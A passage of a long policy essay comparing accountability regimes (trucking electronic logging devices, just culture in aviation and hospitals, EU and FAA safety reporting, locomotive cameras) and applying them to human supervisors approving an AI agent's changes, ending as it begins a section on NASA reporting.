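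At an inspection, the driver transfers the log to a safety official, whose software charts each day and lists possible violations. According to FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023), the agency retains the supporting data only if the official finds a violation.

The law treats these records almost the opposite way from flight data, which the FAA may study but normally may not use for punishment. The trucking statute lets the Secretary of Transportation use device data "only to enforce" motor carrier safety and related regulations, and calls for measures to ensure that enforcement staff use them only to check hours of service. Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?* reports that an appeals judge asked in 2016 whether officers might start using the data for other purposes. The government's lawyer replied that a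 December 2015 policy expressly limited them to hours of service. The U.S. Department of Transportation said FMCSA supported changing the law to clarify that the agency could also use the data for research.

These limits apply to the government, but an employer can still study its drivers' logs. The LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate became the "backbone for corporate surveillance" because the devices come bundled with other ways of tracking drivers.

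Congress required the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to ensure that nobody uses electronic logging devices to harass drivers. Before 2012 the statute contained a similar requirement but also said that such devices could monitor drivers' productivity, a sentence that Congress dropped. FMCSA's *How does the Electronic Logging Device (ELD) rule address harassment of drivers* (2017) explains that drivers can file a written complaint and that the device has a mute function so that it doesn't interrupt them in the sleeper berth. Drivers and carriers can make limited edits to a log, but neither can change the original record.

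Under 49 CFR 390.36, a carrier harasses a driver only if it uses information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would lead the driver to break the hours rules or drive while too tired or ill. A manager who uses the logs to find and dismiss the slowest driver may not meet this definition.

Records can also protect drivers from their employers. FMCSA cites what it calls anecdotal reports from many drivers that electronic logging devices stopped dispatchers from encouraging or forcing them to break the hours rules. An FMCSA study completed in 2014, based on truck-stop interviews with drivers and an online survey of carriers, found no support for the claim that electronic logging caused harassment. But carriers generally chose whether to use the devices at that time, and those that chose them may have treated drivers differently from those that later had to use them.

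### What happened when small carriers switched

The Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the mandate had made trucking safer. It analysed 4 million roadside inspections, and all crashes serious enough to enter federal records, between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018.

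Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group. They compared the change at smaller carriers with that at the eight, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if crashes rose by 10% at small carriers and 4% at the control carriers, the researchers would attribute only the extra six percentage points to the mandate. The method works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the mandate.

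Officials enforced the mandate lightly until 31 March 2018 and strictly, with heavier penalties, from 1 April. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, gives the three researchers' raw figures from an earlier version of their study. The hours column below compares the period before the mandate with the period of strict enforcement. The other two columns compare weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and 2018.

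| Size of carrier | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Unsafe driving violations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck (independent owner-operators) | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Up 43.4%, from 248 to 356 a week | Up 11.6% |
| 2 to 6 trucks | Fell | Up 18.6% | Up by roughly as much |
| Large carriers with their own trucks | Practically unchanged, and already low | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, but not statistically significant |

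Intentional violations include keeping a false log, keeping no log and exceeding the daily driving limit. Among owner-operators, the rate of these violations had already dropped to 8.0% under light enforcement. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that accidents rose by 9% at carriers with 2 to 20 trucks.

The published study estimates that single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate and 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen.

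Scott and colleagues explain this with an idea from criminology called offence displacement, in which people who can no longer get away with one offence commit another that is harder to detect. Many truck drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover 660 miles by driving 12 hours at an average of 55 miles per hour would have to average 60 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours. An inspector could see the extra hour in the device's data, but officers would not use that data to write a speeding ticket.

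### Disputes over the findings

The strongest evidence is for the improvement in compliance, which appeared as soon as the mandate took effect, grew when penalties increased, and was concentrated among carriers that had been using paper logs. FMCSA also reported that the share of driver inspections finding a breach of the driving or duty limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. These rates are much lower than those in the table, partly because FMCSA counted fewer kinds of violation. FMCSA also says that the devices make falsified logs easier to spot. Better detection should have raised the number of recorded violations, so the real improvement may have been larger than the recorded one.

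The evidence on unsafe driving is weaker. In *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, told CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. That is consistent with a rise among the smallest carriers, because an industry total can fall while one group gets worse. His comparison also had no control group, put most of the winter in the earlier period and included the period of light enforcement in "before". But the researchers' measure also has a weakness, because it counts the violations that officers recorded, and FMCSA says electronic logs gave officials more time for other enforcement. Some of the increase at small carriers could reflect closer attention from officers.

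The trade magazine Overdrive objected that the researchers had not controlled for miles driven or considered who was at fault in each crash. The researchers say in their article that they accounted for national freight volume and the number of registered carriers. Neither control would show whether small carriers drove more miles than usual in 2018 while large ones did not. If small carriers did drive more, their accidents and speeding tickets could both have risen without anyone driving less safely.

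The benefit that the government predicted would also have been hard to detect. It predicted 1,844 fewer crashes a year, or about 35 a week. FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates* gives the working paper's average before the mandate as 1,717 crashes a week, so the predicted reduction was about 2%. The weekly average rose to 1,912 under light enforcement, which ran through the winter, and fell to 1,703 under strict enforcement. With swings this large, a study covering less than nine months of the mandate could easily miss a 2% improvement. However, carriers that had been using paper logs should have benefited more, and their accidents went up.

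*Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022) examined deaths rather than all recorded crashes, and found that the mandate had failed to reduce road deaths and may have increased them. This adds support, but both studies used difference-in-differences, so both could be wrong if another change in late 2017 affected their comparison groups differently.

Earlier research found fewer crashes among trucks whose carriers had chosen to install electronic recorders. But most of those trucks belonged to large carriers, which may have been safer for other reasons. FMCSA still maintains that better compliance reduces the risk of crashes caused by fatigue, and that what it knows so far matches its original estimates. It also acknowledges in its report that pandemic exemptions, new hours rules and a new drug and alcohol database make the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate. The evidence gives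 good reason to doubt that the mandate produced a large safety benefit, but it doesn't establish that the devices caused more crashes.

### Obeying the hours rule and driving safely

Driving hours are a stand-in for fatigue, and fatigue is only one cause of crashes. The National Academies report cites a 2006 federal study of 967 crashes, in which investigators judged which factors were present in each. They recorded fatigue for 13% of the trucks and travelling too fast for the conditions for 22.9%. These figures suggest that a driver who rests more but also speeds more could easily end up no safer, though they don't measure how much each factor raises the risk.

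Waiting can make the trade-off worse. Large carriers can often leave a trailer at a warehouse and pick up another, but small carriers usually have to wait for their trucks to be loaded or unloaded. A driver who waits four hours generally has at most ten left in the 14-hour window. If the driver then hurries to finish on time, the device still records the hours correctly and an inspector will find no violation.

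Drivers may also change their behaviour in response to inspections. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply immediately after a roadside inspection, and interprets this as a strategic response to enforcement. A driver who has just passed may not expect another inspection soon, or may be trying to recover the time lost to the inspection.

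The same gap could appear in the supervision of AI agents. If a regulator required a recorded human approval before every important action, companies would probably produce the approvals. They might also give each supervisor more agents to watch, so each approval got only a few seconds of attention. The logs would show full compliance even though supervisors were catching fewer mistakes.

### Is the rule at fault?

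Supporters of enforcement can reply that Congress asked for better compliance with the hours rules and got it. If better compliance didn't make the roads safer, the government should change the rules instead of going back to logs that drivers can falsify. On this view, accurate records are useful partly because they help reveal a bad rule. It would have been hard to know whether the limits worked while many drivers were ignoring them.

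Scott and colleagues suggested that more flexible hours might help small carriers cope with delays at warehouses. FMCSA loosened the rules in September 2020, but according to Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress*, violations then rose significantly while crashes and deaths stayed mostly flat. The pandemic disrupted trucking over the same period, so this is weak evidence either way, but it gives no sign that flexibility was what the earlier rules lacked.

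Another option is to raise drivers' pay so that they have less reason to exceed their permitted hours. *Can Increased Trucker Salaries Lead to Safer Roadways?* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes such a proposal by Shengyang Ju and Michael Belzer. Hourly pay might also reduce the incentive to speed, although the National Academies report notes that the effect would depend on how high the rate was.

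Regulators could instead monitor speed as well as hours. Carriers often buy the logging device together with a tracking system that reports a truck's speed to the office, and Bryan credited these systems with the fall in speeding he saw. If he is right that drivers slowed down because someone could see their speed, that would support the case for enforcement, since it suggests that monitoring changes whatever behaviour it covers. However, each behaviour left unmonitored would then become a reason to extend monitoring. In Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, the research foundation of the owner-operators' association, which had sued to stop the mandate, agreed that the devices had not improved safety. It warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for devices that limit trucks' speed.

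FINRA's approach avoids some of this because its rule sets a broad standard instead of a single number. Signatures alone don't satisfy the rule, since an examiner may ask whether the reviews were reasonable. But judging that takes skill and time, and two examiners may disagree, whereas a roadside officer can check an 11-hour limit in minutes.

If the rule is to blame, someone also has to work out a better one, which requires information about ordinary days as well as violations. Device data could show how long drivers wait at particular warehouses, or whether those who use all 11 hours crash more often than those who stop after nine. But FMCSA discards the logs of drivers who followed the rules, and the law restricts its use of the rest for research.

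## The case for judging by conduct: just culture

An organisation needs honest accounts from the people who work under its rules in order to improve them, but it must also be able to enforce the rules by punishing people who ignore them. Supporters of just culture think it can do both if it bases punishment on what the person did and knew at the time, regardless of whether anyone got hurt. In principle, it also shouldn't matter whether the facts came from a recorder, an inspector or the person's own report.

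Organisations often judge errors by outcome rather than conduct. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a guide for hospital executives, describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. An error that caused no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. If a nurse had more than 55 points, the hospital could dismiss them for gross negligence. Marx estimates that an intoxicated nurse who harmed nobody might score between 10 and 20, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died could score over 80. He objects that people cannot control when a mistake will happen.

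Marx also sees problems with punishing every deliberate breach of a rule, although that seems fairer. A nurse may have to break a rule to save a patient. Deliberate breaches are also very common. One American airline found them in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and most came from habits that mechanics had not realised were dangerous. If an airline punished every breach, mechanics would say they had followed the procedure, and the airline would not learn why they had stopped following it.

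### Reason's five questions

In 1997 the psychologist James Reason published a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by airlines, regulators, air traffic services and unions, explains how to use the tree. A panel works through it separately for each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or serious incident.

The panel starts by asking whether the person intended both the action and its consequences. If so, the act may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the police. The panel then asks whether the person was under the influence of alcohol or a drug known to impair performance. Reason considers someone who took a drug for a medical reason less blameworthy than someone who took it for recreation.

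The panel then asks whether the person knowingly broke safe operating procedures. If so, it must also check whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the tree leads to a "possible reckless violation". If not, it leads to a "system-induced violation", which puts much of the responsibility on the organisation.

If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, the panel applies what Reason calls the substitution test. It asks the person's peers whether someone equally well motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If they say yes, the person is probably blameless. Otherwise, the panel looks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience before it considers negligence.

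If someone passes the substitution test, the last question is whether they have a history of unsafe acts. Such a history suggests that they need training or counselling, but it does not make them culpable. The working group adds that someone may keep making errors because the task makes errors likely, or because of a recent trauma or distraction in their life.

The labels "possible reckless violation" and "possible negligent error" leave room for judgement. According to the working group, Reason would treat only malevolent damage and recreational substance abuse as clearly unacceptable. In his foreword to the guide, he describes a grey area between unacceptable and blameless acts, where organisations have to decide case by case.

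### Marx's four kinds of behaviour

Marx sorts conduct under four labels, and a single event can fit several of them.

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Human error | The person should have acted differently, and inadvertently caused or could have caused a bad outcome |
| Negligence | The person failed to take the care expected of them, and should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
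| Recklessness | The person was aware of such a risk and consciously disregarded it |
| Intentional rule violation | The person knowingly broke a rule, whether or not they saw any risk in doing so |

One of Marx's examples is a hospital worker who took blood from a patient early in the morning. The bright lights annoyed the patient, so the worker turned them off quickly and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knew she had to do it at the bedside. A nurse had put down an unlabelled tube nearby, and the worker labelled that one too. The patient later received the wrong type of blood and had a moderately severe reaction. Marx classes this as an error, negligence and an intentional violation, but not as recklessness, because the worker had not seen a serious risk in labelling the tubes a few steps away.

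In another example, a laboratory technologist needed a second person to check a unit of blood before she issued it. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she forged an absent colleague's initials and issued the blood unchecked. The unit was correct and nobody was harmed. Marx still considers her the more culpable of the two, because she understood why the second check mattered and skipped it anyway.

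Marx would reserve discipline for recklessness or worse, so the technologist could face punishment but the worker who mislabelled the blood would not. He quotes a commentary on American criminal law which argues that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care before they act, but he thinks hospitals gain more by hearing about negligent errors than by deterring them. He points to large reductions in adverse events in aviation and industrial safety, though these could have had many causes besides lenient discipline.

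Marx has since changed his categories. He described three in an interview with the patient safety website PSNet. According to Patient Safety Solutions, another such site, he described five in 2019. Newer versions often put "at-risk behaviour" between human error and recklessness. The worker who mislabelled the blood probably belongs in that category.

### An approval without opening the file

Suppose an AI agent asks a supervisor for permission to change a file that controls when a company pays its suppliers. The company requires supervisors to open a file before approving any change to it. The supervisor clicks "accept" two seconds after the request arrives, without opening the file, and the change stops a week of payments.

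Under Reason's tree, this is not sabotage, because the supervisor meant to click but did not mean to stop the payments. Assuming she was sober, the result depends mainly on whether she knew the rule and could have followed it. If the agent sends 200 requests a day and each file takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take almost 17 hours, and the panel should find a system-induced violation. If it sends ten, checking them would take only 50 minutes, and the panel should consider a reckless violation.

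If she didn't know the rule, the panel would ask other supervisors what they would have done with the same request and workload. If they would have clicked too, she is probably blameless. If they would have opened the file, the panel should check whether anyone had trained her to do so.

Under Marx's approach, approving the change was an error and probably negligent, because a supervisor should know that an unread change can do damage. If she knew the rule, it was also an intentional violation. But it was reckless only if she recognised a substantial, unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway, so the two methods can give different results.

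| What the supervisor knew | Reason's tree | Marx, with discipline only for recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| She knew the rule and had time to follow it, but thought the change was harmless because the agent's last hundred had been fine | Possible reckless violation | Intentional violation and probably negligence, so no discipline |
| The company had no such rule. She knew the change could stop payments but wanted to go home, and her colleagues would have done the same | Probably blameless | Recklessness, so discipline |
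| She knew the rule but had far too many requests to follow it, and saw no particular danger in this one | System-induced violation | Intentional violation, so no discipline |

In the second case, a panel using the tree would excuse the supervisor because her colleagues are just as careless. Reason and Hobbs partly addressed this in 2001 by adding a foresight test, in which the panel considers whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. The supervisor would fail this test, but the panel should still apply the substitution test afterwards, so a shared bad habit can count in her favour.

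The psychologist Patrick Hudson developed a version of the tree for the oil company Shell. It deals more directly with shared habits. For routine violations, which people explain by saying that everyone does it, he recommends coaching the staff at every level who tolerated them. Here that would include the manager who saw hundreds of two-second approvals and did nothing.

Both methods depend on what the supervisor knew and believed, which the log cannot show. She has a reason to say she saw no danger if the company disciplines only recklessness, or that she had never heard of the rule if it disciplines every knowing violation. Marx raises the same problem about the mislabelled blood, asking whether the worker would have told a different story if admitting the violation could have led to discipline.

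Outcomes can also affect whose conduct is examined. The supervisor may have approved files unread every day for a year, but Reason designed his decision tree for acts that contributed to an accident or serious incident. If the company examines her conduct only after the payments stop, she faces a panel because of bad luck, while equally careless colleagues do not. Judging consistently by conduct would require the company to review some approvals that caused no trouble.

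### The line in European law

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* applies just culture to civil aviation. It requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and certain other staff to report events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Employers must also run a system for voluntary reports of other hazards.

Article 2 defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for conduct in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The first part resembles Reason's substitution test, because it compares a person's conduct with what someone of their background could reasonably do.

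Article 16 gives three main protections to people who file reports:

- Under paragraph 6, governments may not start proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches of the law that they know about only because someone reported them. National criminal law can override this.
- Under paragraph 7, if disciplinary or administrative proceedings do take place under national law, nobody may use information from a report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions.
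- Under paragraph 9, an employer may not subject any of these people to "any prejudice" on the basis of what the reporter disclosed.

Paragraph 10 removes all three protections in two situations. The first is "wilful misconduct". The second is "a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care the situation plainly required. The second applies only if the conduct also causes "foreseeable damage to a person or property" or "seriously compromises the level of aviation safety".

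The second exception is hard to meet. If a similar law covered supervisors of AI agents, one who trusted an agent after a hundred good changes would probably keep her protection, because the risk was not obvious to her and might not have been obvious to others. The first exception is less clear. Under Article 2 of the regulation, wilful violations are not tolerated, while Article 16 withdraws protection for wilful misconduct, and the list of definitions includes neither term. A mechanic who knowingly skips a step that everyone skips can't easily tell whether a report about it would be protected.

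Employers must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules explaining how they will apply these principles. The rules give a mechanic some way to find out in advance which conduct the employer will punish. Each country must also appoint a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks the promise.

The regulation departs from the pure principle in one respect, because it still matters how the conduct came to light. Paragraph 9 bars prejudice based on information the reporter supplied, so it would not stop an employer from acting on what an inspector saw. The practical reason is that the mechanic might not have filed a report without protection, whereas the inspector would have seen the conduct anyway.

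### Sorting reports by committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) relies on agreements between US airlines, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes an event review committee made up of an airline manager, an employee representative and a specially qualified FAA inspector. The committee decides whether each report qualifies for the program, investigates what happened, and recommends training or changes to procedures.

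The committee decides by consensus, which means each member must find the decision acceptable, though not necessarily ideal. Their superiors are not supposed to overrule them. If the members cannot agree about a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it. A 2018 law, which the FAA reprints in *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, creates a presumption that a report qualifies, so the committee needs a reason to reject it.

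The guidance tells the committee to exclude reports of:

- reckless conduct, meaning "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety or a safety standard"
- intentional conduct, where the person knew that a law or rule prohibited what they were doing
- possible criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five"
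- events outside the scope of the person's job.

The committee may also exclude a repeated violation if it has already dealt with the same cause, or a late report if the FAA has another source of information about the event. It can accept a deliberate violation if the captain broke a rule to handle an in-flight emergency.

ASAP is stricter than Marx would be because it excludes intentional violations. A pilot who knowingly skipped a required check but honestly thought it made no difference would be much like the worker who labelled blood at the nurses' station. Marx would want to hear from that pilot without threatening discipline, but the ASAP committee would have to reject the report.

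If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who filed it, provided they complete any training or other corrective action. The airline should keep this training out of the employee's personnel file. If a report mentions a colleague who hasn't filed one, the committee can invite that colleague to file one and receive the same consideration.

How a rejected report can be used depends on why it was rejected. The FAA may use the full text of a "Big Five" report and the committee's interviews as evidence, and the airline may use the report for discipline. For other rejected reports, the FAA can use only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to begin its own investigation, and must gather the rest of its evidence elsewhere. A pilot who confesses to recklessness may therefore face an FAA penalty, but the FAA normally cannot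 use the confession as evidence.

An airline may still discipline a pilot whose report the committee has accepted, as long as it relies on information independent of the report. Suppose a pilot descends 1,000 feet too low and reports it, and a controller separately complains to the airline. The FAA would take no action over an accepted report, but the airline could discipline the pilot based on the controller's complaint. This might look to the pilot like punishment for reporting.

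### Four airlines without a programme

American Airlines started the first such programme in 1994, and by the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 at more than 70 operators. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) reports that pilots at Delta stopped participating in 2006, and that the pilot programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for renewal. The airlines and unions all said they supported ASAP, but they disagreed about whether and when an airline should penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report.

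The pilots' union at American Airlines accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW, a Texas television station. The union wanted stronger protection written into the agreement. Kevin Cornwell, a union official, said, "We will not accept any process that labels our pilots as reckless". A company spokesman replied that American would have preferred to keep the existing terms and that the union had refused to extend them.

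Terry Maxon of the Dallas Morning News saw it somewhat differently. In a passage that AeroSafety World (2008) quotes, he wrote that both sides had wanted new wording. The union wanted more protection, and management wanted to exclude pilots it thought did not deserve any. If Maxon was right, both sides accepted that some pilots should lose protection but did not trust each other to decide which ones. An outsider would need the details of the captains' cases to know whether American had punished honest errors or the union was defending recklessness.

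The two sides had other quarrels. Pilots had accepted pay cuts after the September 2001 attacks and later learned of executive bonuses. A faction hostile to management had also recently won control of the union. The programme's lapse during a bitter labour dispute is weak evidence that its rules were faulty, especially since most other programmes continued.

Delta and its pilots agreed to restart their programme in January 2009, with terms similar to those at Northwest, the airline it had just merged with. Some in the industry blamed the problems on the requirement to renew each programme every two years. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought they would probably never have arisen without it. Rory Kay, ALPA's safety chairman, preferred to keep some form of renewal because new managers and union officials have to earn each other's trust. The FAA has since made the programmes continuous,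 with a review every two years, but any party can still withdraw at any time.

Comair also had trouble with its mechanics, who joined a separate programme in 2008. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* reports that their union accused Comair and the FAA of punishing mechanics who filed reports and of leaving the union out of decisions. Comair denied this and said it supported the programme. The mechanics were disputing more than which conduct should be punished, because they believed Comair and the FAA were running the committee without them.

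### Cameras in the locomotive cab

American passenger railways have a mixed-use regime with no committee. Section 20168 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, which Congress passed in 2015, provides for cameras in the leading cab of passenger trains, pointing both at the track and at the crew. Instead of sorting conduct, the law lists what a railway may do with the recordings:

- check that crews are following safety laws and the railway's own rules
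- help investigate the cause of a reportable accident or incident
- document crimes or monitor unauthorised people in the cab
- serve other purposes that the Secretary of Transportation considers appropriate.

A railway may discipline an employee who tampers with a camera, but the law forbids a railway to use a recording "to retaliate against an employee". The law also restricts what the government can publish from recordings of accidents under investigation.

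The section bans retaliation but does not define it, so a dispute may depend on why a manager looked at the video. If a train driver complains about long shifts and a manager then searches weeks of video for a minor breach, that looks like retaliation. But if the manager finds the same breach during a random check, the railway is using the recording for a purpose the law expressly allows, and it could probably discipline the driver.

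The law therefore limits an employer's reasons for punishing a worker, while under just culture, discipline depends on the worker's state of mind. A driver who forgets a rule and one who deliberately ignores it have the same legal protection against retaliation, and neither is guaranteed that honest errors will go unpunished.

The Federal Railroad Administration put the law into effect with its rule *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023). The agency expects most of the safety benefit to come from deterrence, since crews should behave more safely if they know that supervisors may watch them frequently but at random. It reviewed the research but could not determine how effective the cameras would be. It estimated the cost at roughly $42 million to $87 million over ten years and described the benefits without quantifying them. Passenger railways have until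 October 2027 to install the cameras. The rule does not apply to freight trains, but many freight railways have chosen to install cameras.

This approach works better for a camera than it would for ASAP, because the camera records whether or not the crew wants to help. But the railway may still lose the crew's explanation, as can happen with flight data.

### Who draws the line?

A railway that reviews its own recordings also decides, at least at first, whether it is enforcing a rule or retaliating. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects to this kind of power in his book *Just Culture*. He argues that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where it lies. In his view, someone has to decide that an act was reckless, rather than simply discover it in the evidence. That person usually decides after learning how badly the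 act turned out, and may have an interest in the answer.

The manager of the supervisor who approved the unread file might call the risk obvious, since the file controlled payments. Other supervisors might say that the agent had been reliable for months and that nobody had time to open every file. Both sides could apply Reason's tree honestly and reach different conclusions. If the manager also set the workload, calling the supervisor reckless would help the manager avoid questions about it.

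Dekker favours a restorative approach, which begins by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. In this case, the unpaid suppliers need their money and perhaps compensation. The supervisor may owe them and her colleagues an explanation, and the company may owe her a workload that lets her read what she approves. She would still be accountable, but mainly by explaining what happened and helping to put it right.

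This avoids labeling her, and it brings in the suppliers, whom Reason's tree leaves out. But it depends on her willingness to take part, and it is less suited to careless approvals that have not yet hurt anyone. If she goes back to approving files unread, the company will at some point face the hard decision of whether to take the job away from her.

Reason argues in his foreword that a "no-blame" culture fails to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly do dangerous things. GAIN Working Group E adds that employees would find a blanket amnesty hard to take seriously. Marx knew of no organisation, even among those that called themselves blame-free, that would not discipline someone for recklessness. If he is right, an organisation that abolished its written line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct would still enforce an unwritten one, and workers would have to guess where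 it was.

Defenders can accept much of Dekker's point about power and still want a line between acceptable and culpable conduct. Reason says that an organisation should negotiate that line before anything goes wrong, and the European regulation requires employers to consult staff. Reason also reports that aviation organisations that tried this found only around 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events culpable, so most people could report without fear. He calls this a general indication and doesn't cite a study. Even if the figure is right, a pilot deciding whether to report still has to guess whether a committee will find their actions culpable.

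Giving workers a vote on the committee should make that guess less frightening. The FAA's earlier guidance, *AC 120-66B* (2002), defined consensus as the agreement of every representative, but this did not keep American's programme going. A vote gives a union influence over how the committee treats a report, but not over discipline that the airline bases on other evidence.

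## Does fear of punishment reduce reporting?

Supporters of learning only and of just culture both assume that people who expect punishment will keep quiet about their mistakes. Disputes like the one that ended American's reporting programme are a poor test of this, because reports stop when a programme ends, whether or not the pilots are afraid. Better evidence comes from cases where a law, a prosecution or a regulator changed the risks of reporting and someone counted the reports before and after. None was a controlled experiment, and in most of them something else changed at the same time.

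### Denmark: publicity, then a new law

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal what was in the safety reports it held. Christensen (2007), who was the authority's director of quality and analysis, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that airlines and other operators then reproached the authority, and that accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

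This is better evidence about fear of publicity than about fear of punishment. An airline may not want its mistakes in the newspapers, and a pilot may just be embarrassed. The two fears overlap, because a published report could also alert a prosecutor, but Christensen doesn't mention any prosecutions.

The Danish parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes three changes that took effect together that August:

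- failing to report a safety occurrence became illegal
- disclosing a report became illegal for the authorities
- prosecutors could no longer bring a case against someone on the basis of that person's own report.

Over the next two years, pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. The authority also created a new type of report for air traffic control, which revealed a substantial number of events it had not known about. In 2002 it received 3,617 reports, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. The increase lasted, and according to Christensen the average was still about 3,700 reports a year in March 2007.

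The government credited the whole package, and we can't tell from the figures how much each part contributed. Controllers who had never thought minor events worth reporting might have started reporting them because the law now required it, or because there was now a form for it. But a duty to report is hard to enforce by itself, since the authority usually can't penalise someone for not reporting an event it never hears of. This makes it more likely that the promises of confidentiality and immunity contributed.

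Part of the increase may also have been a recovery from an earlier fall. The Danish paper doesn't give the baseline year for pilots' reports. If those reports had halved, as the total did, and stayed at their 1998 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would still have left them about an eighth below their 1996 level.

### The Netherlands: a prosecution without a penalty

In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines 767 abandoned their take-off from Amsterdam in low visibility when they saw a 747 being towed across the runway. Three air traffic controllers were later prosecuted. Moxon, an aviation journalist, writes that the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. Eric Kroese, the head of the Dutch air traffic control service, said, "We are still suffering because of it."

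This case bears more directly on the claim than Denmark's 1998 fall in reporting, because the state prosecuted individuals. It also suggests that a prosecution can discourage reporting even if it ends without a penalty, because controllers may still want to avoid years of investigation and a trial.

An editorial in Flight International dates the prosecution to 2000 and reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, had not seen a similar fall across the continent. If a change in air traffic or in European reporting rules had caused the Dutch fall, other countries should have seen one too. But Eurocontrol's central reporting system was new and might have missed a wider fall.

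The 50% figure comes from the controllers' employer, which wanted legal protection for its staff. Neither article states the counts, the years compared, or whether prosecutors relied on the controllers' own reports. If the evidence came from radar and radio recordings, staying silent after a similar incident would give a controller little protection. Some controllers may have stopped reporting in protest rather than out of fear.

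### Near collisions with and without immunity

Between 1956 and 1971, the United States twice offered protection to people who reported near collisions between aircraft, and twice withdrew it. Under the first scheme, the government promised confidentiality and could not use a report to start enforcement, although it could still act on other evidence. According to the FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), the government ended this scheme because new reports added nothing to what it already knew. FAA staff would instead investigate each near collision and could recommend enforcement.

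Nine years later the agency believed that fear was depriving it of information. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) announced a year of immunity for everyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The FAA also offered to keep reports from the public on request. It extended the immunity through 1969, and FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) then extended it to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure the effect of its safety changes. Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) reprints the FAA's official explanation for ending the immunity, which was that later data had confirmed the 1968 findings.

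The natural test would compare reports from just before and just after immunity ended at the end of 1971, but the available totals are much further apart. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) estimated in January 1970, while immunity was in force, that over 2,000 near collisions were reported a year. A federal table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, gives 568 for 1980. That is more than 70% lower, but the lack of immunity was not the only difference between the two periods.

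Reporting became less convenient as well as riskier when the FAA ended immunity for pilots who reported near midair collisions. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) shows that the agency cancelled its postage-free reporting form the same day, so pilots had to report by radio or telephone or contact an FAA office. But the FAA had promised to respond to reports with corrective rather than disciplinary action, so pilots still had some reassurance after 1971. From 1976 they could report to NASA instead.

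It is even disputed whether the immunity attracted many reports. Finlayson and Ims (1983), who studied aviation reporting for the American nuclear regulator in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, describe pilots' response to the FAA's scheme of the late 1960s as "generally apathetic" and blame a lack of confidence in the promised immunity. That is hard to reconcile with 2,000 reports a year, so the American figures can't show how many reports the immunity produced.

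### Why pilots report to NASA

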